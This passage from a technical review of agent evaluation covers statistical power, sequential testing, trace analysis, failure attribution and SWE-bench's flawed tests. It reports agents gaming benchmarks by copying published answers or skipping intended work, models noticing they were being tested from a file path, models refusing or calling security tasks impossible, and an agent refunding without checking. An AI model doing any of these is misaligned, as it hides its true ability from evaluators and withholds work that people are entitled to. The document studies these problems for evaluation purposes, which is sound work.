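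Smaller suites can detect only large effects. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task comparison reaches significance only if the results of at least six tasks change, all in the same direction. A change to the agent that truly improved 5% of tasks would reach significance 7.9% of the time, and an 80% chance would require 157 tasks. That number is too low for most agents, because it assumes that no task gets worse by chance. If the results of 13% of tasks change, as in the coding example, an 80% chance requires 400 tasks.

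Miller's advice that new suites should have at least 1,000 questions rests on an example with a 3-point difference and no variation between trials. With the trial variation that Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions with one trial each.

Tests with many short questions can detect much smaller losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether compressing models to run faster had made them worse, and could confirm measured drops of as little as 0.3 points. If the result changes on one question in ten, a drop of that size becomes significant at about 30,000 questions. A test that large is practical with short questions, but rarely with agents that work on each task for several minutes.

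Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which checks only for losses and so detects them more easily. If the coding results had been reversed, with 40 tasks newly broken and 25 newly solved, the exact one-sided p-value would be about 0.04. The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms. Trying many prompts and testing only the best-scoring one raises it further.

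A test can find no significant loss even when there is one. The confidence interval is more useful for a release decision because it shows how large a loss is still consistent with the results. For the new prompt, the interval starts at −0.1 points. The developer can't yet be confident that the prompt is better, but if the tasks are independent, a loss of more than a point is unlikely. If the new prompt is cheaper to run, that may be enough to ship it. These calculations don't account for faults that the suite doesn't test for. Regressions in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed its tests and reached users.

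### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Stopping a test early can save money, but if a developer checks an ordinary p-value after each of ten equal batches and stops once it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests avoid this by setting stricter stopping rules in advance.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a testing tool that uses one of the oldest, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose an agent used to pass a task 90% of the time, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running total of the evidence:

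- Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.69.
- The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89.

One failure therefore cancels out about six successes. The limits keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% and the chance of missing the regression near 10%. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials at either success rate, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. Bhardwaj reports an average of 34 trials for an agent that has regressed, but the paper's formula gives 54.

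AgentAssay can also return a verdict of "inconclusive" when the trials don't justify a pass or a fail. If the required pass rate is 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 trials, the confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the agent's true pass rate could be above or below the requirement. If it passes 180 of 200, the same rate over more trials, the lower end of the interval rises just above 85% and the verdict is a pass.

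Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks for $227. In the comparison of testing methods, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, which is 78% fewer. But every agent passed every trial, and Bhardwaj introduced no regressions. With no failures, the running total falls by the same amount after each trial and always reaches the limit after the same number of trials. The experiment therefore measured the saving in the easiest case and didn't show how often the test catches a real regression.

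The tool's second method summarises each trace as a set of numbers, such as how many steps the agent took and which tools it used, and looks for shifts in them. Bhardwaj reports that it detected 86% of behavioural changes, although other parts of the paper give 79% and 80%. The pass rate never moved, so none of these changes made the agent succeed less often. The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded traces instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can't detect a regression in a new version, which has no recorded traces yet.

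### Running only some of the questions

Another way to reduce testing is to run part of a suite and estimate the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The researchers collected 574 runs over 52 days, used the first 287 to find patterns in the results for each question, and tested several shortcuts on the other 287.

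The most accurate was adaptive testing, which chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Its simplest form gives every question a difficulty and every version of the agent an ability, and predicts that

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The program picks the question that the agent's predicted chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%, because that result is the hardest to guess, then uses the result to update its estimate of the agent's ability. After a set number of questions, it predicts the remaining results. With 200 questions, a fuller model that estimates several abilities instead of one had an average error of 1.03 points from the full score, compared with 1.79 points when the 200 questions were chosen at random.

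Meta deployed a simpler method with an error of about 1.4 points at 200 questions. It sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into 200 equal bands and takes one question from the middle of each. The questions stay the same in every run, so developers can compare versions question by question and run all the questions in parallel. The same subset had an average error of about 1.5 points on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent.

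She and Lin state that they didn't test whether the shortcuts catch regressions or lead to the same release decisions as the full test. An average error of 1.4 points is small for tracking progress over months but large for comparing two versions that differ by 3 points. The full score also varies by chance, which adds uncertainty on top of the shortcut's error. A fixed subset of 200 questions leaves out the other 319, so it can miss a fault that affects only a few of those.

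Skipping questions whose results rarely change is riskier still. Kübler and colleagues recommend it for detecting damage from compression, because those questions add cost but little information. A related method, tested by She and Lin, reused past results for questions the agent nearly always passed or failed. It was less accurate than the alternatives at similar cost. It also assumes that the agent will keep passing the questions it has always passed, which is what a regression suite is supposed to check.

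### Differences between the test machines

All these calculations assume that the two versions ran under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the same agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing limits, and its score rose six points from the strictest to the loosest, while crashes and other machine errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The score barely changed between the strictest limit and three times the resources that Terminal-Bench recommends, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could now use methods that needed more memory.

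The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this effect. It advises being sceptical of leads of less than three points on public leaderboards unless the test setups are documented and matched.

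More tasks don't remove this kind of error. If the new prompt ran on machines with more memory, a 2,000-task test could give a p of 0.0002 even if the prompt made no difference. The remedy is to run both versions over the same period on identical machines, alternating between them and spreading the trials over several days. Comparing a new version with stored results from the old one is therefore a risky way to save money, though Bhardwaj treats the comparison as valid. If the machines or their limits have changed since the old version ran, the developer needs to run the old version again.

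## What does a trace show that a score does not?

Two versions of an agent can get the same score while working in very different ways, and a low score can come from a fault in the test. Developers read traces to find out what happened.

### What a trace contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task, the tools and the system prompt. The execution is the loop of model replies, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading, including the grader's instructions and decision, which are needed to check the grade.

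Tracing tools usually store this record as nested spans. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times, its input, its result and a link to the operation that started it. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a $140 ticket, and the airline gives refunds within 24 hours of booking. The trace of one trial might look like this:

- Trial: cancel the Denver flight
  - Model call: decides to look up the booking
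  - Tool call: look up booking → booked 20 hours ago
  - Model call: decides to check the refund rule
  - Tool call: search policy
    - Document search → three passages
    - Model call: summarises the passages → full refund within 24 hours
  - Model call: decides to cancel and refund
  - Tool call: cancel booking → cancelled, $140 refunded
  - Model call: informs the customer
  - Grader: database matches the expected state → pass

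The policy search contains a model call of its own. If the agent had applied the wrong rule, the nested spans would show whether the search had found the wrong passages or the model had summarised them badly.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has emerging conventions for spans like these. A common format lets developers use the same tools to examine traces from different agent frameworks. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used OpenInference, an OpenTelemetry derivative that supports agents, to record 148 traces of agents doing research and repairing software.

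Gaps in a trace make failures harder to explain. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which full traces improved failure diagnosis by up to 76.5% compared with traces that omitted the agents' inputs and context. Even error messages can matter. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful behaviour whose error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which let the models tell that they were being tested. Researchers noticed this only later. The model's visible reasoning can also be missing or unreliable.

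### Two trials with the same outcome

In a second trial of the cancellation task, the booking lookup times out. The customer has mentioned buying the ticket yesterday evening, so the agent cancels it and pays the refund without retrying the lookup. The database ends in the same state as in the first trial, and an outcome grader passes both.

The second trial is unacceptable because the agent would have refunded anybody who claimed to have booked recently. Its score is no lower, because the customer in this task is telling the truth. A new version of the agent could skip the lookup far more often than the old one and still get the same score. Once the developer sees the problem in the trace, they can add a task in which the lookup fails and the customer is wrong about the date.

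*Annotrace* (2026), which introduces a tool for labelling the steps of a trace, gives a real example. An agent answered a question correctly, but its trace contained eight wasted rounds of searching and a verification step that its own reasoning contradicted.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of traces from public tests and compared the problems they found with reports from evaluation organisations. They sorted the problems under three headings: whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will be useful in practice, and whether the agent is safe to deploy. A score can overstate or understate ability, so the first heading covers two cases, which makes four to look for in total.

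A trace can show that an agent succeeded without doing the intended work, in which case the score overstates its ability. Some web-browsing agents found the test's own dataset online, recognised it as "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers. Agents attempting security challenges found published solutions containing the exact strings they had to submit. Another agent was instructed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the code, but it read text files instead.

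Scores can also be too low. Researchers at Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, raised results on a security test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug made METR's HCAST suite underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were refusing some security tasks, and the test counted each refusal as an inability to do the task.

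An accurate score may still be a poor guide to usefulness. On web tasks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) can stop an agent even if its other skills have improved. Time limits can make a slightly faster agent look much more capable. In one set of security tests, performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million, so a test with a lower token limit is weak evidence of how well an agent would do with more.

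Finally, a score can hide harmful actions. Customer-service agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Web agents have acted without the user input that a policy required.

These cases show that each problem occurs, but not how common it is in a typical suite. When a developer compares two versions, a problem matters most if it affects them unequally. A missing package that stops both versions may leave the difference between their scores unchanged, but the harness bug in Buleandra's data-analysis tests hurt the older model more than the newer one.

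### Principles for reading traces

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. A developer looking for deleted databases needs a search that misses as few as possible. False alarms matter less, because the events are rare and a person can check each one. To estimate how a common habit affects success, the developer has to control both kinds of error.
2. Confirm that the trace contains the essential evidence. Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without seeing the instructions it received.
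3. Write a precise rule for labelling behaviour, and check the labels against human judgement on traces that played no part in writing the rule. When two models looked for faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline suite, they found over 90% of those that people had identified, but about 30% of the tasks they flagged were sound.
4. Measure how the labels relate to success. If nearly all the cheating occurs in failed trials, it can't have raised the score much.

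The risk ratio is a simple measure for the fourth principle. It is the success rate with a behaviour divided by the success rate without it. Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 75 of the 100 trials where it runs the project's tests before finishing, and in 50 of the 100 trials where it doesn't. The risk ratio is 1.5. This doesn't prove that running the tests helps, because the agent may run them mainly on easy tasks. To find out, the developer can instruct one version of the agent to run the tests every time and compare it with the original.

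### Would better tests make traces unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that most of their examples come from badly built tests, so developers should fix the tests. They agree in theory, but argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. In practice, fixing the tests also depends on traces. People found the missing packages and the published solutions by looking at what the agents had done.

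A test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that passes by copying a published solution will fail when there is nothing to copy. Some people object that only results matter, so an unexpected shortcut is a sign of skill. This objection is stronger when the shortcut would also work for customers, and the trace helps the developer decide whether it would.

The third objection is that reading traces at scale requires LLM judges, which are expensive and make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few traces closely is worth more than running extra trials for the same money. They offer no experiment comparing the two. Their first claim holds for narrow questions, such as whether an agent refused a task, but finding the step that caused a failure has proved much harder.

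### A seven-step procedure

Dubois and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and METR, set out a procedure for analysing large numbers of traces. They illustrate it with agents that scored unexpectedly low on security challenges.

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the low scores.
2. Prepare the data. They removed empty and incomplete runs, put the rest into a standard format and ended up with 1,247 traces from four models.
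3. Explore the traces. Reading some by hand, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording.
4. Refine the question. "Can we trust the scores?" became a question about whether refusals were causing the failures.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or model that looks for a pattern. Theirs was a language model that sorted traces into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. On the first few traces, it sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.
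6. Validate the scanner. On 400 traces, its category matched the human label 99% of the time. The check also turned up agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, and the researchers added these to the definition of an indirect refusal.
7. Use the results. A developer can rerun the affected trials, compare refusal rates between models or test whether refusals predict failure.

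The 99% figure probably overstates how well the scanner works. One researcher supplied the labels, and the team reused the same validation set to check the scanner after changing the definition. A fresh set, which the third principle of Kirgis and colleagues requires, would have been a fairer test.

The guide also suggests which traces to read first. Successes with very few steps may involve a shortcut, and trials that stop near a time or token limit may point to a badly designed task. Traces from agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones are also worth reading. A model used to scan traces should cite the lines that support its verdict, because models sometimes report events that aren't in the trace.

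A developer comparing two versions should run the same scanner on both sets of traces. Changing the model behind the scanner can change its verdicts, so the developer should validate the scanner again after a switch. Dubois and colleagues advise that human raters shouldn't know which result the researcher expects. In this comparison, that means hiding from the raters which version produced each trace.

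### Finding why two versions differ

A developer can start with the tasks whose results changed. For each one, they compare a successful trace from the old version with a failed trace from the new one and look for the first step where the agents acted differently, ignoring trivial differences such as timestamps. Suppose both versions of a coding agent read the bug report and find the right file. The old version then runs the program to reproduce the bug, while the new one starts editing immediately.

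This first divergence may have nothing to do with the failure. Two runs of the same version also diverge, as Bjarnason and colleagues found even at a temperature of zero, so the developer needs several traces from each version. If the old version reproduces the bug in nine of ten trials and the new one in two of ten, the change has probably made the agent less likely to reproduce the bug. To test whether this matters, the developer can restore the part of the prompt that encouraged reproducing the bug and run the task again. If the success rate recovers, that is good evidence of the cause.

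The cause can also come before the first visible difference. *TelemetrySuffBench* separates the origin of a fault from the first visible deviation and from later symptoms. For example, if a tool returns an outdated price, the agent may behave normally for ten steps and then charge the wrong amount.

Classifying failures shows whether the same problem recurs across tasks. *TRAIL* offers a ready-made set of categories under three headings:

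| Type of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inventing a tool's result, choosing the wrong tool, ignoring an instruction |
| Planning and coordination | Losing track of earlier information, repeating the same call, drifting from the goal |
| System execution | Timeouts, missing access keys, exceeding a service's limit on requests |

The developer should classify the failures of both versions, because the change may not have caused a type of failure that the old version also had. For example, if 10 of the new version's 25 new failures are timeouts, they look like a regression, but the old version may also have had 10 timeouts, on different tasks.

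### How well can models find the faulty step?

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tested whether models can locate errors automatically. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. Step t is decisive if

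Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the systems to check.

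The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: reading the whole trace at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. For the exact step, the best accuracy was 14.2%, compared with an average of about 11.6% for random guessing. In the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell close to zero. On *TRAIL*, which requires a model to find and classify every error, the best model in 2025 scored 11%.

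Newer models do much better but are still unreliable. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 of the same failures, all from shorter traces of at most ten steps. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of them, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed useful evidence. Even so, missing about half the errors in such short traces is a poor result for models that can complete long tasks themselves.

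*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that judges each span of a trace separately and then combines the results. On *TRAIL*, a model located errors up to 12 times as accurately with this system as when it judged the whole trace at once.

Some high scores on these tests come from patterns in the data. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the collection by Zhang and colleagues, plants an error at one step of a run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the test, the agent's reasoning never appears after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, without using any information about the task. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the test's single-agent runs because models have nearly mastered them, and clues like this one may partly explain why models do so well.

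A failed run may also have no faulty step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures on τ-bench. They replayed each agent's changes to the database and looked for the first change that made the correct result unreachable. Only 66 failures (11%) had one. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed over to a human while success was still possible. By convention, the labels for those failures mark the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chose the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data. For these failures, asking what the agent should have done next is more useful than asking which step went wrong.

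When a developer compares two versions, counts of diagnoses across many traces may be more trustworthy than any single diagnosis. In one of the systems Zhang and colleagues studied, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they rarely found the right step. A similar count could show that the new version fails more often than the old one while searching or while editing. The developer should still check a sample from each version by hand, because a judge may misread one version's style more often than the other's.

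### Turning a failed run into a test

After writing a fix for a fault, a developer needs to confirm that the fix works and that the fault doesn't return. Running the agent again may not help, because the model may not repeat the mistake. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns the recorded failure into a test.

Chronicle records an agent at its boundaries, the points where it calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. At each boundary, it saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers repeated calls, so the second call to the same model has its own record. It also removes passwords and other secrets before saving.

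Docker's session recording replays the model's recorded outputs. A full replay does the same at every boundary, so only the ordinary code between boundaries runs. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

One of the paper's examples is a trading agent. A customer wanted to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The fix is a limit on the value of an order, built into the order tool. The test works like this:

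| Step | In the recorded run | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| First model call | Requests the sale of 1,000 shares | Returns the recorded request |
| Order tool | Sells the shares | Runs the new code |
| Second model call | Responds to the tool's result | Runs live |

The test holds the model's mistake fixed and checks whether the new tool blocks it. It passes if the tool refuses the order.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including a refund of the wrong amount, an email sent to too many people and a deleted production file. In all six, the faulty code failed the test, while the fixed code and a harmless edit both passed. A comparison test that replays every boundary failed all three versions, because it returned the recorded unsafe result whatever the new code would have done.

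They also made 192 copies of the fixed tools, each with one small change, to see which the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51. Another 110 behaved the same as the fixed tools on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests don't check, such as a status label. None of the copies the tests missed allowed the recorded unsafe action.

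The 110 undetectable copies show how little one recording covers. The trading test checks only one order, of about $190,000. A limit mistakenly set at $150,000 would pass this test but still let through an order a hundred times larger than the customer wanted. The developer needs tests with other amounts, and these can be ordinary unit tests if the limit is simple.

The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests themselves. Each agent had only three steps, and a fixed script replaced the model. With a live model, the parts of the test that depend on its replies could give different results from run to run.

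Replay also becomes less reliable the more a new version changes what the agent does. Suppose the old booking agent searched for morning flights and the new one searches for afternoon flights. The recording has no afternoon results. Chronicle finds recorded outputs by the name of the boundary and the number of the call, so it could return the morning results for the afternoon search. It raises an error if the agent makes more or fewer recorded calls than before, but not if the agent makes the same calls in a different order.

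Cut-point replay therefore works best for changes in the harness, such as a new check inside a tool. For a new model or prompt, the developer can turn the failed run into an ordinary task by restoring the database to its state before the failure, giving the agent the same request and letting its tools respond live in a safe copy of the system. The new version can then take a different path and get accurate replies from the tools, though the developer has to run the task several times.

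## Does code that passes the tests make a coding agent better?

Most public benchmarks for coding agents follow the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of its tasks that OpenAI selected with expert reviewers in 2024, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks. In all three, an agent's code counts as correct if it passes certain tests.

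### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that somebody posted on GitHub and that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It submits a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

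- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. They come from the change with which the developers resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass after the patch. They are a regression suite for the rest of the project.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django can open a command-line session with a PostgreSQL database, and the task is to simplify how it passes the password by using the PGPASSWORD environment variable. Environment variables must contain text, so the developers' own fix converts the password to text first. The fail-to-pass test sends the password "secret" and checks that it arrives.

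A patch that skips the conversion passes this test because "secret" is already text. The same patch fails if a website's settings store the password as a number. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 agent patches that had passed despite this fault. All 25 failed when they added a test with a numeric password. A developer could object that the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so to pass the new test, the agent had to work out for itself that it should handle them.

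### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Maintainers, the people who look after a project, want a patch to pass the tests, but they also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often patches that pass the tests would satisfy maintainers.

Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged into their code, and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

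The maintainers accepted 68% of those human patches, so even good work often fails a review. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

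The 68% baseline is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty, so they understate how uncertain the size of the gap is. The finding still holds, because the gap would be between 16 and 30 points across that range.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. Poor quality included wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards. Some rejections were therefore about taste, but others were for faults that the tests had missed.

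METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises the code in response to a reviewer's comments. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

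In the study, acceptance also appeared to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

### When a flawed test still ranks two versions correctly

A developer comparing two versions of an agent needs to know which is better, and a test can answer that even if both scores are too high. Let q be the share of tasks for which a version writes an acceptable patch. Let s be the share of acceptable patches that the tests reject, and w the share of unacceptable patches that they let through. Then

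test score = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)w

If s and w are the same for both versions, the difference between their scores is

(q_new − q_old) × (1 − s − w)

The better version still scores higher as long as s + w is less than 1, but by a smaller margin. If s is 10% and w is 30%, a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many tasks.

The ranking can be wrong when the tests' error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose both versions write acceptable patches for half the tasks, but 40% of the new version's bad patches pass the tests, compared with 30% of the old version's. The new version then scores five points higher even though it is no better.

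METR's results include real differences in code quality, which the tests don't check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

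| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models attempted 95 tasks, so a difference of three passes could easily be chance. A developer looking only at the tests would have had little reason to choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also swapped places by time horizon depending on who judged the work. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so the exact minutes deserve little weight.

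Yu and colleagues found a similar problem among the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had a language model write patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had originally passed, or 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it 3.2 points behind the former runner-up, whose score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%.

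All 30 entries changed rank, but this is less striking because they were already so close. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to compare the 29 pairs of adjacent entries in the top 30 and found no significant differences. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks could distinguish them.

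### OpenAI's audits

A low score can also come from faults in the tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the examined tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. These faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full suite. OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

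OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's visible reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Tests like these favour a model that has memorized the original fix, so switching to such a model may raise an agent's score without making the agent better at new issues.

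OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Over eight months, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, investigator agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

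The faults fall into four main types, which affect scores in different directions. In this table, the first two examples come from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the third is the password task, and the last is invented:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions | Too low |
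| Underspecified prompt | The tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only passwords that are already text | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The description asks for oldest-first order, but the tests require newest-first | Usually too low |

A model can pass a broken task. If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, but the best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587. It must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the lower count of broken tasks. It may have submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted, or guessed or remembered requirements that the prompt left out. Some of the tasks counted as broken may also have been sound.

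A developer can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the score, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published score should come with an audit trail. The trail would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

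### Finding tests that are too strict

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models look for overly strict tests. The models read each task's issue and tests and decided whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks where this was already known, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

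One flagged task concerns a Django form that crashes when someone enters a very large number as the year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue, but the test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the date as entered stops the crash but fails the test, even though the form already treats other invalid dates that way.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. In that comparison, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. The higher pass rate on flagged tests supports the judges' flags, but it doesn't prove that every newly passing patch is correct.

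If all the rescued patches counted, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The strict tests may therefore have lowered one agent's score by up to 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, more than another's. The top 30 agents' scores span only 8.8 points on the leaderboard that Liu and colleagues analysed.

The result also matters for METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. But the sample was small, and METR didn't choose it at random. If the tests reject acceptable patches more often than METR found, the true gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions is smaller than 24.2 points.

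Faulty tests become a bigger problem as agents improve. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top agents solved, but 85% of the tasks that none of them solved. If a developer drops the easy tasks to make a suite harder, a larger share of the remaining tasks will be faulty, so they should first check those tasks by hand or with similar judges.

### Building tasks from real regressions

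Besides fixing reported bugs, coding agents review other people's changes and write tests, and SWE-bench measures neither. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built tasks for all three jobs from regressions that developers had introduced and later fixed.

The system starts with a fix whose description names an earlier change as the cause of the bug. It runs the tests that developers changed in the fix on the project before and after the repair. A useful test fails on the version with the bug and passes on the repaired one. The system repeats both runs in fresh environments, and a language model checks that the earlier change caused the failure.

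In one case, developers of the monitoring program Checkmk replaced "None", Python's marker for a missing value, with an empty list while tidying up code. Another part of the program treated the list as available information, so it reported a network connection as down instead of checking the traffic counters. Four of the five tests from the later fix passed on both versions, so only the fifth, which exposed the regression, became part of the task.

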